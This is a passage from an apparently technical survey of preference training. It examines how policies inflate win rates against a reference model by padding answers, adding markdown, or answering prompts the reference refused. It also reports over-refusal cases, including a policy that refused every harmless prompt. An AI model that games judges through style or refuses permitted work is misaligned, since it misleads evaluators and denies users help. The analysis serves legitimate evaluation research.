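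The length correction doesn't adjust for other aspects of style unless the developer adds them to the regression. In the experiment with the biased reward model, iterative DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 10.2% to 33.1%, while the share of answers with bold type rose from 0.4% to 26.9%. Attributing the whole gain to formatting would be wrong. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also report results for two similar models that other groups trained on more preference data. One had a length-controlled win rate of 33.4% and used bold type in 8% of its answers, while the other had a win rate of 31.3% and used bold type in 42%. Both used lists in about half their answers, so lists might account for more of the gain than bold type does.

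### Length penalties and balanced data

Developers can also discourage length during training, as Singhal and colleagues did by subtracting a penalty from the reward that increased with the answer's length. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, and the model won 44% of comparisons with the model trained without the penalty. If the models lie on a single quality scale, the penalized model would have beaten the SFT model about 57% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary training. The penalty therefore removed part of the gain, though this judge may have overvalued that part.

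Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from the reward model's training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often, which worked much better on Stack than on WebGPT. On Stack, the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, well below the SFT model's 203, and beat the ordinary policy 57% of the time. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a policy can improve on the reference without writing more. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, its scores still correlated with length (0.62).

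Balancing formats has a similar drawback. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted every pair containing bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became less accurate on a standard test. They did better by training the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and formatting, then discarding the formatting score. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54% with little or no loss of accuracy.

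Length penalties are still in use. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, train small role-playing models by comparing pairs of the policy's own answers. They multiply each winning answer's reward by the length of the shortest winning answer to the same prompt, then divide by the answer's own length. If two answers win and one is twice as long as the other, the longer one's reward is halved.

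The length adjustment favours short winners over long ones, but it may not stop answers from growing. If the judge prefers a 190-token answer and a 200-token answer to two 100-token ones, the winners' rewards are multiplied by 1 and 0.95, while both short answers get the full negative reward. Training would still push the policy towards longer answers. Cao and colleagues tested removing the pairwise comparisons and the diversity reward, one at a time, but not the length adjustment, so its separate effect is unknown.

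### Judges in 2026

The most recent test suggests that padding has become a poor way to win. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) took pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions and used GPT-4 Turbo to add redundant sentences to one answer in each pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to favour the padded answer. All five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, tended to reject it, even when it was the better answer. This is also a bias, because the prompt included an instruction to ignore length.

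*Reliability without Validity* (2026) likewise finds almost no preference for length among 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human verdicts. The highest verbosity bias score was about 0.01. The paper warns against generalising this result, which comes from one set of instructions and one measure of length.

An experiment with somewhat older judges is less reassuring. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In some pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In others, both answers had the same content, but one had markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type. The table converts his bias scores to win rates, counting each tie as half a win.

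| Judge | Longer version wins | Markdown version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |

The length test used only 50 pairs, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may have no length preference. The preference for markdown is stronger and more widespread. It also seems to exceed any gain in readability, since two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on average.

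The three studies disagree about length partly because they measured different things. Soumik used a minimal prompt that didn't mention length, whereas Lukassen and colleagues told the judges to disregard it. Their padding was also obviously redundant, whereas a policy in training would be more likely to find additions that look useful, such as the paragraphs on the life cycle of wasps. A judge that rejects mere repetition might still reward those. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, so their results do not show whether the newest judges still have the preference that Soumik found. Judges are still sensitive to tone, because rewriting an answer to sound angry, sad, fearful or cheerful changed the 2026 judges' verdicts about as much as those of the 2024 judges.

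Training often relies on smaller reward models, which have changed too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five of them on school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The four newer models favoured concise solutions, choosing the correct one 75% to 85% of the time when it was concise and 56% to 71% when it was wordy.

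A newer reward model can still learn to favour length from training data that favour it. WorldPM did so in the Echo-N1 experiment, and the frozen classifier of Wiliński and colleagues had a similar fault. Before training, a developer could pad some of the SFT model's own answers, add bold type to others, and have the judge compare them with the originals. If the padded copies won 70% of the time, a trained model with a 70% win rate over the same reference might have learned only to pad its answers.

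## Evidence on refusals: winning by answering what the reference declined

How much a policy can gain by answering what the reference refused depends mainly on how often the reference refuses. Suppose the reference refuses a share q of prompts, the trained policy answers them and wins a share w of those comparisons, and the two are evenly matched on all other prompts. The policy's win rate is then

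(1 − q)·0.5 + q·w = 0.5 + q(w − 0.5)

If the reference declines 20% of prompts (q) and the policy wins 95% of the comparisons on those prompts (w), refusals add 9 points, as they did to policy A's lead in the earlier two-policy example. If q is 2%, they add only 0.9 points, too few for a test with 2,000 comparisons to detect. Against a model that answers the same prompts as well as the policy does, w falls to 50% and this advantage disappears.

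Refusals add less to the policy's win rate when it also wins more than half of the other comparisons. If the reference refuses in a share q of comparisons, and the policy wins a share w of those and a share v of the rest, refusals add q(w − v). For example, if the reference refuses 20% of the time and the policy wins 95% of those comparisons and 65% of the rest, refusals add 6 percentage points.

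### How refusals fare with voters

In practice, w is lower than 95%, at least when people judge. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons, each with one prompt and two responses. He labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them, which was right on 88% of held-out examples. The classifier separates ethical refusals, which give a moral, legal or safety reason, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of information or ability to answer.

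Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, lost 51% and tied 41%. With ties counted as half a win, opposing responses had a win rate of about 71% against ethical refusals and about 64% against technical ones. Both figures include comparisons in which both models refused, which probably account for many of the ties. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%.

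Refusals were also rare, with ethical refusals making up 2.7% of responses and technical refusals 3.2%. A policy that answered everything would gain only about one point from the refusals of a typical Arena model, or at most 2.4 points if ordinary answers never tied with refusals. An SFT model would have to refuse far more often for refusals to explain much of a win rate.

A policy can also beat a refusal by refusing more gracefully. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, though the data can't show whether length was the cause. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that of the refusal strategies it tested, flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative.

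A weak model can also benefit when a strong one refuses. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, fitted a model of users' choices to data from the same site. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let lower-quality open models compete on risky prompts.

### Harmless, harmful and unanswerable requests

Many of the requests refused in Pasch's data seem to have been harmless, like the question about the wasps' nest, so answering them would be a real improvement. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, which included requests for jokes and for help with cheating in video games. On these prompts, the other response had a win rate of 74%.

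On the flagged prompts, the other response still had a win rate of about 66%. A flag does not prove that a request was dangerous, and the other response may have been harmless or another refusal. But a judge with these preferences could reward a policy for complying with requests that the SFT model was right to refuse. (Pasch also breaks the flagged prompts down by topic, but two pairs of categories have identical percentages despite different numbers of prompts, which suggests a copying error.)

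How far training would go in that direction depends on τ, the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the SFT model refuses a dangerous request in 99% of attempts and the judge prefers compliance to refusal 65% of the time. With τ at 0.1, the best policy complies in 4.3% of attempts, up from 1%. If the judge instead prefers compliance 95% of the time, the best policy complies in 48% of attempts. With τ at 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiment, even the 65% preference would make the best policy comply almost every time.

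A model can't answer some harmless requests, such as a question about today's gold price when it has no access to current data. On these requests, the policy can beat an honest refusal by making up an answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports a user experiment in which participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinated ones, and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were occasional, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants still rated hallucinated answers higher.

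### Judges that favour caution

A policy can also win by refusing prompts that the reference answered, if the judge rewards caution. Suppose the policy starts to refuse 10% of prompts, all harmless, and the judge prefers its refusals 80% of the time. Its win rate rises by 3 points. With Arena voters as judges, its win rate would instead fall by 2.4 points, because refusals of unflagged prompts won only about 26% of the time there.

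Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two language models judge the same Arena comparisons.

| Judge | Ethical refusal wins | Loses | Ties | Win rate (ties as half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama were both more lenient towards ethical refusals than the voters were. Part of the difference in wins arose because the models called fewer ties. When both responses are refusals, a voter may well call a tie, while a model that picks one of them gives a refusal a win. But the difference remained when Pasch ran a regression that adjusted for the opponent's type of response. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Neither model was more lenient than voters towards technical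 refusals, so the leniency seems to be about safety, not brevity or an apologetic tone.

Even so, ethical refusals lost more often than they won with both model judges, so a policy would still gain, on average, by answering, though less than it would with human judges. Pasch's results therefore do not show that a policy could win by refusing more, although it might on particular kinds of prompts.

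A training run at OpenAI shows the reverse case more clearly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) added human safety comparisons to a reward model's training data, where they made up only 1% of all comparisons. The policy they trained on the reward model's scores refused every harmless prompt in their test set. The annotators had followed detailed guidelines, but only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data came with an example of a bad refusal. The safety data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer.

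As in the length experiments, the policy was maximising a learned score, so the reference did not cause this failure. Comparing the policy with the SFT model under that reward model would probably not have exposed the failure, because the reward model scored refusals and helpful answers almost the same.

### Refusal rates before and after preference training

Early chat models were known for refusing harmless requests. In *Lecture 9* of his post-training course, Lambert gives the example of Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model from 2023. When asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program, it refused because it would not help to harm "any other living being". Lambert blames an overly cautious period of development, not the training method, and says the problem faded quickly.

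Some SFT models still refuse many harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, which also refused 40.5% of harmless ones. After DPO it refused 11.0% of them, and it still refused every harmful prompt in the test. By the formula above, that change alone would raise the win rate against the SFT model on harmless prompts by about 13 points if answers beat refusals 95% of the time, or 7 points at the 74% rate from the Arena. Much of this would be a real gain in usefulness, though not every answer is helpful. The SFT model gave a helpful response to only 18% of the harmless prompts, so about two in five of its responses were neither refusals nor helpful.

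Preference training can also make a model refuse more. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety data lowered a model's accuracy on an over-refusal test from 91.84% to 80.67%. That run started from the SFT model and also used it as the reference.

A fall in refusals after training doesn't prove that the judge rewarded it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Those tokens were ordinary web text for one version and safety material for the other. After the same SFT, the two refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs then lowered that rate by 32.2 points in the web-text version and 24.0 points in the safety version.

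General preferences might well favour answering over refusing, but a model can also lose refusals without being trained on preferences. When Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on one arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web-text version also lost much more of its refusal behaviour than the safety version. A reward for correct arithmetic has nothing to do with refusals, so the loss must have been a side effect of training. The same side effect could raise a policy's win rate over a reference that refuses often, even if no training comparison involved a refusal.

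### Scoring refusals separately from quality

One remedy is to take the decision about refusing away from the judge of quality. The idea is older than current methods: Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant had already treated the two aims as separate signals. Mu and colleagues used a reward model that had learned only from judgments of helpfulness, and added a rule-based score:

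total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

Each φᵢ is a number describing the response, usually a language model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about it is true, such as "the response refuses" or "the response criticises the user". The researchers' written policy specifies whether a prompt calls for an answer, a brief refusal or, when a user mentions self-harm, a sympathetic refusal. They chose the weights wᵢ so that the total reward ranked responses as that policy requires. On the wasp question, a refusal would lose reward whatever the reference had done, while the reward model would still rank one answer against another.

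The researchers used 518 hand-labelled responses to refine the instructions for the language model. They compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. The safety comparisons in the middle row are the human data described above, after the researchers corrected the imbalance.

| Reward | Harmless prompts answered | Responses without disallowed content | The same, on unsafe prompts from real chats |
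|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 69.3% |
| With human safety comparisons | 84.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based score | 97.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

Members of the research team labelled the responses for the first two columns of results without knowing which model had written them. The test had only 283 prompts that called for an answer and 70 that called for a refusal. An automated classifier produced the last column.

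The rule-based score removed most of the needless refusals, but the resulting model was somewhat less safe than the one trained with human safety comparisons. On unsafe prompts from real chats, 4.0% of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the other model. Adding the score to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data also cut a smaller policy's needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. All three policies scored similarly on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

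Developers can make the same separation when they label data. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations. It uses a language model to sort responses into answers, refusals of unsafe requests and refusals of safe ones, and it classifies the user's reaction in a separate step. An annoyed reply therefore need not count as evidence that the refusal was wrong.

Along with an overall win rate of, say, 71%, a developer could report the policy's win rate when both models answer, say 65%, and each model's refusal rate on harmless and harmful prompts. Readers could then work out what the overall win rate would be against an opponent that answers everything.

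### The missing experiment

No published training run seems to isolate the gain that comes from a reference's refusals. Mu and colleagues changed the reward but not the opponent, and Lu and colleagues compared models that refused at almost the same rate after SFT. A direct test would run the same training against two references that differ only in how often they refuse.

The simplest version needs one SFT model and a set of harmless prompts. The developer stores the model's answers, then makes a copy in which refusals replace a random 20% of them. The developer then trains two policies from the SFT model, one to beat each set, using the same judge, KL penalty and number of steps. If both policies beat ordinary answers 65% of the time and refusals 95% of the time, the one trained against the original answers will have a 65% win rate over its reference, and the other will have a 71% win rate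 over its own. With 2,000 comparisons for each policy, the sampling error in that 6-point gap would be about 3 points either way, so the developer could detect it.

The two policies should then be compared with each other and with an outside model that answers every prompt. If they do equally well, the refusals only inflated one policy's win rate. But saturation on the refused prompts might also have slowed that policy's learning, in which case it would lose most direct comparisons with the other policy despite its higher win rate over its own reference.

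This design can't show what happens when the policy has to unlearn its own refusals, because the SFT model rarely refused. To test that, the developer would need a second starting model that refuses more, which is easy to make. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning on refusals alone made three models refuse more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and two others within 30. Mixing in helpful examples lowered the rate to between 14.0% and 22.6%, while the models still refused at least 90% of harmful prompts.

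Training each of the two starting models against each of the two sets of stored answers would take four runs and would separate the effect of the policy's refusals from the effect of its opponent's. The developer would first have to check that the starting models are evenly matched on prompts they both answer, since fine-tuning on refusals may also make the remaining answers shorter or more guarded. Each run would need several repeats, because Lu and colleagues' two models looked alike after SFT but responded differently to the same training.

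## Comparisons with stronger models: which gains carry over

A comparison with a stronger model should reveal whether a policy has only learned to exploit the faults of its reference. A lower win rate doesn't by itself show that the original gain was specific to the reference, because almost any policy wins less often against a stronger opponent.

### What a lower win rate shows

Suppose a policy beats the reference 90% of the time, odds of 9 to 1, and a strong model beats the reference 95% of the time, odds of 19 to 1. If all three models lie on a single quality scale, the formula for predicting direct comparisons gives the policy odds of 9 to 19 against the strong model, a win rate of 32%. The whole gain has carried over, even though 32% is far below 90%. The reference would win only 5% of the time against the strong model, so training has multiplied the odds by nine against that opponent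 too.

The reference's own result against the strong model is therefore the figure to compare with. Let p₀ be the reference's win rate against the strong model, p₁ the policy's win rate against the strong model, and p the policy's win rate over the reference. Measured in log odds, the share of the gain that carries over is

(logit p₁ − logit p₀) / logit p

| Policy's win rate against the strong model | Share of the gain that carries over |
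|---|---|
| 32% | 100% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 0% |

The share is zero in the earlier example of the padded, terse and complete answers, because the padded and terse answers each win 30% of the time against the complete one.

A policy that only repairs a fault can pass this test. The policy that only stopped refusing the wasp question won 75% of the time against its reference and 50% against a model that always answers. The reference would win 25% against that model, so the share is 100%. But the test doesn't show that the policy improved only on prompts the reference refused.

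A shortfall needs cautious reading too, because variation between prompts or sampling noise can produce one. If the reference wins 25 of 500 comparisons with the strong model, its true win rate could plausibly be from 3.4% to 7.3%. That uncertainty alone puts the policy's predicted win rate between 24% and 41%.

A changed order is a clearer warning. If a single scale fit all the results, the policy that does better against the reference would also do better against every other opponent, so a reversal means that no such scale fits. But the developer needs an opponent that can rank the policies reliably, and the strongest model available may be a poor choice, because an opponent that wins or loses nearly every comparison gives little information about the difference between two others. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026)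 ranked 22 models by their results against one baseline at a time, then checked each ranking against one based on all 231 pairings. Their correlations imply that 5 pairs of models changed order when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, compared with 21 for o3, the strongest, and 20 for Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest.

### Improving the starting point

Starting from a better SFT model can also show how much of a gain depends on the SFT model being weak. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, with base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, and also had GPT-4 and an early version of Claude answer the same prompts.

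For training with feedback, they first fine-tuned a base model on one teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from this fine-tuned model, asked GPT-4 or Claude which was better, and trained on the verdicts with DPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on a teacher's answers to all the prompts, without feedback. They then measured the models' win rates over text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The model that had given the feedback also judged this test.

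| Teacher for SFT | Feedback training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | Starting level |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Gains of over 10 points in many cases |
| Same model as the judge | No | As good as the row above, or better |
| Same model as the judge | Yes | Little or no further gain |

Llama 7B was an exception, gaining much less than the others from GPT-4's feedback on top of GPT-3.5's answers.

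These results suggest that the gains came from a weak starting point, not from exploiting the SFT model's faults. Sharma and colleagues measured every gain against text-davinci-003, which had no part in the training. The gain carried over to this third model, whereas a policy that had only learned tricks for beating its SFT model should have gained little against it. A developer could get a similar result by fine-tuning on better answers. Once the SFT model had learned from GPT-4, it apparently already did most of what GPT-4's feedback would have taught it.

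Sharma and colleagues also swapped two models' training pairs, and the results give a second reason to doubt exploitation. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 after training on pairs that included its own SFT answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs with Llama 7B's answers. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Both differences are within sampling error. If each model had mainly learned to avoid its own faults, it should have gained less from training on the other model's answers. However, both SFT models had imitated GPT-3.5, so they may have shared many faults.

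The judge is the weak point of the experiment. GPT-4 was the teacher, the source of feedback and the judge, and it may prefer answers in its own style. The original AlpacaEval leaderboard carried a warning that GPT-4 and Claude might favour longer answers and models fine-tuned on their own answers. Repeating the experiment with Claude doesn't remove the problem, because Claude then had the same three roles. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers may therefore have scored well partly because the model learned to sound like GPT-4. The experiment can't establish the abstract's claim that the gains from feedback are due "virtually entirely" to the weaker teacher.

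Sharma and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a simulation that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers are centred around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Training on comparisons between the student's own answers improves the student, but imitating the teacher improves it more, because the student almost never writes an answer as good as the teacher's that the judge could prefer. The closed form of the best policy has the same limitation.

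### AlpacaEval's harder baseline

AlpacaEval later moved to a stronger opponent. According to its documentation, the original leaderboard used text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge, while AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo for both.

Scores should fall sharply when the baseline changes from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo, even if every earlier gain was general. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo beats text-davinci-003 98% of the time (an invented figure). A model that beat the old baseline 90% of the time should then beat the new one about 16% of the time, and a model that scored 95% should score 28%. The gap between the two models grows from 5 points to 12, which makes them easier to tell apart.

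If preference-trained models fell further than predicted, or dropped below models they had previously beaten, that would be better evidence that their gains were specific to the old baseline. But the judge changed along with the baseline, so either change could explain a model's fall. A developer could separate the two effects by keeping the old judge and changing only the baseline. The package already includes results for some important models under other combinations of baseline and judge.

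The two baselines also differ in style. In *RLHF progress*, an article about the preference-trained Tülu 2 models in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert notes that GPT-4 Turbo's answers were much longer than his team had expected. A model that had benefited from giving longer answers than text-davinci-003 could therefore lose part of its advantage against GPT-4 Turbo, even with the same judge.

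Human votes give a rough idea of what to expect against the new baseline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from the organisation that ran the site, gives ratings based on comparisons between many models. A lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1217. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, at 1105, would be expected to beat it 34% of the time. Zephyr-7B-beta, a smaller model also trained with DPO, had 1045 points, which implies 27%. So even a respectable open model would have lost most of its comparisons with the new baseline, with people as judges.

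The new baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, is now a weak opponent for the best models, much as text-davinci-003 was for GPT-4 Turbo. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, says the leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024 and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026.

### Automatic scores and human votes

In *How RLHF works, part 2*, published in Interconnects in 2024, Lambert argues that developers were using preference training mostly to raise scores on AlpacaEval and similar leaderboards, without a proportionate improvement in Chatbot Arena. He cites papers reporting scores that put 7-billion-parameter models above GPT-4, which he considers impossible. He also cites models released by Snorkel AI and Contextual. Contextual's is apparently the model that fell well behind Claude 3 Opus when AlpacaEval began to correct for length.

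Lambert's explanation is mainly about the judge. In many popular datasets, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, and it tends to pick long answers in its own style. Most of the preferred answers came from OpenAI's models or resembled their output, while many rejected ones came from weaker open models. Training on such pairs makes long answers in GPT-4's style more likely, and a GPT-4 judge then scores them higher.

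A weak opponent might add to this effect, but comparing the two leaderboards can't show how much, because their judges, prompts and opponents all differ. On Chatbot Arena, people judge the answers, users write the prompts and each model faces many opponents. Human votes on AlpacaEval's pairs of answers would isolate the judge's contribution.

Zephyr's ranking raises the same difficulty. The *Zephyr* paper reports that the model surpassed Llama-2-70B-chat on MT-Bench. On Chatbot Arena, however, Llama was 24 points ahead, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. A reversal like this can indicate an opponent-specific gain, but both models had been through preference training, and the two tests used different prompts and scoring methods. The reversal is better evidence that MT-Bench measures something different from voters' preferences.

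Lambert thinks some gains from preference training are real. His example is Starling Beta, which another group trained from OpenChat with a reward model and PPO. It rose ten places on Chatbot Arena. Its answers became longer, but in a way he thinks helped the people judging them.

Climbing ten places may mean only a modest improvement in win rate, though. In the December 2023 table, GPT-3.5 Turbo was ten places above Llama-2-70B-chat but only 43 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. An earlier version of Starling was six points above OpenChat-3.5 in that table, which corresponds to a win rate of 51%. Starling had only 2,250 votes, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

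### Learning from weak and weaker answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that weak answers can work very well as training material, although the comparisons so far might suggest otherwise. They hypothesize that a model can improve by learning to prefer one weak answer to an even weaker one, even when imitating the better of the two would make it worse.

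Geng and colleagues' main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model. The standard recipe for its preference training uses answers from much larger models, and GPT-4o scores them to decide which answer in each pair should be preferred. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced both the answers and the scoring. They took one answer from a small model and one from an even smaller model in the same family, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. GPT-4o's judgments matched these labels on 80.5% of the pairs it checked from their best dataset. They then trained the SFT model with DPO.

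| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Average on 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | Standard Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

Training on the best of the cheap datasets worked as well as training on the standard one. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 36.1, although Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred answers, scored only 17.8. If quality lay on a single scale, that rise would correspond to the trained model beating the SFT model about 80% of the time. The AlpacaEval 2 result is direct evidence of a gain against a strong opponent that had no part in the training. Most of the other benchmarks have no opponent, because they check answers to mathematics, coding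 or knowledge questions.

Qwen 2.5 3B, which supplied preferred answers, scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the SFT model's 31.2, so the SFT model's rise to 42.6 after training could reflect better mathematics in those answers. The gains with two other models are harder to explain this way. Llama 3.2 3B was slightly worse than the SFT model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (75.7 compared with 76.0), yet training the SFT model to prefer its answers to those of the 1B model raised the SFT model's score to 81.5. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 11.4 points worse than the SFT model on the overall average, but preferring its answers still produced a gain of 2.1 points.

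Geng and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which answer in each pair was preferred. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, which raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain was small, but none of the preferred answers were better than what the model could already write.

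This work complicates the conclusion that preference training adds little after SFT on good answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on strong sources, including answers written by humans and GPT-4o, but it still gained about six points on average from preference training. Further fine-tuning on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model helped it less than DPO with the 3B model's answers. Sharma and colleagues' successful runs were somewhat similar. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, neither answer in a training pair came from a stronger model than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 or Claude only judged the answers.

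### Why a difference is not an opponent

When the objective is to maximize the win rate against weak answers, the policy has little left to gain once it nearly always wins. Geng and colleagues' method instead uses weak answers in fixed pairs, and the judge never evaluates the policy's own answers. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, so the policy can keep learning from a pair after its own answers have become better than both.

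In a small experiment on formatting, Geng and colleagues started with Llama 3.2 3B, which used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. They trained it on pairs of answers with different numbers of headings and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
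| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

The model learned from the pairs that more headings were better, and it ended up turning almost every word into a heading. If the judge had instead rewarded it for using more headings than a reference answer with two, the untrained model would already have won most comparisons and would have had little to learn.

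Geng and colleagues analyse a simplified version mathematically. A student classifies inputs x as 0 or 1, using a list of weights θ, and gives the label 1 the probability σ(θ·x). Two teachers with weights θ_c and θ_r supply the preferred and rejected labels, y_c and y_r. The change in the student's weights that most increases log p(y | x) is

(y − σ(θ·x))·x

Training raises the log probability of the preferred label and lowers that of the rejected one, so the update is the difference between two such terms:

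(y_c − σ(θ·x))·x − (y_r − σ(θ·x))·x = (y_c − y_r)·x

The student's own prediction cancels out. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and both teachers' weights have length 1, the average update is (θ_c − θ_r)/√(2π). Let θ* be the ideal weights, also of length 1, and let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between θ* and each teacher's weights, which measure the teachers' accuracy. The part of the update that points towards θ* is then

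(α_c − α_r)/√(2π)

This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however poor both are and however good the student is. The teachers' shared errors cancel, but their separate errors remain in the update. Geng and colleagues prove that in high dimensions these errors rarely reinforce the student's own, so for most pairs of teachers a suitable amount of training improves the student. With too much training, the student starts to learn the teachers' errors. DPO is more complicated than this model, but the calculation shows why training on a weak pair can still improve a strong student.

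Training on pairs can still instill the wrong preference, such as one for length, and the experiment with headings shows how far training can overshoot. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger differences in answer quality generally gave larger gains, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But training the SFT model to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was making good answers less likely, because even the rejected answers were much better than the SFT model's own.

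Replacing a weak reference with better answers is therefore not always the right fix. A developer who wants to use the SFT model's poor answers could pair them with slightly better ones in the same style, so that the two differ mainly in quality.

### Choosing settings by wins over the SFT model

The SFT model can also influence the result of training even when it is never the opponent. Developers usually try several learning rates and penalties and keep the model that scores best. If the score is the win rate over the SFT model, they may select for the same narrow gains that training against it would reward.

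Tiapkin and colleagues chose the settings for all three methods this way, although none of the methods trained against the SFT model. For two of the methods, the grid in their appendix has nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty. For the third, their own Nash Prox, they also varied how quickly a second reference model followed the policy.

If two settings produced policies A and B from the earlier example, a developer selecting this way would keep A, which mostly repairs refusals and terse answers, and discard B, which does better against a stronger model, before making any direct comparison. Selection can only choose among gains that the runs produced, so its effect should be weaker than that of training against the SFT model, but it grows with the number of settings the developer tries.

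The choice of judge adds to the risk. Tiapkin and colleagues trained with a small preference model but used a much larger one, Gemma-3-27B, both to select the settings and to make the final comparisons. The selected settings may therefore produce answers that this judge rates more highly than other judges would. They also excluded comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order of the answers, about 40% on average. The remaining pairs probably differed more obviously, for example because one model answered and the other refused.

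A win rate over the SFT model also leaves out the KL penalty, so choosing settings by win rate tends to favour those that let the policy move further from the SFT model. Nash Prox ended up with the lightest KL penalty in the grid, 0.001, though it also has a penalty ten times as large for moving away from its recent versions. But the other two methods ended up with the middle value, 0.01.

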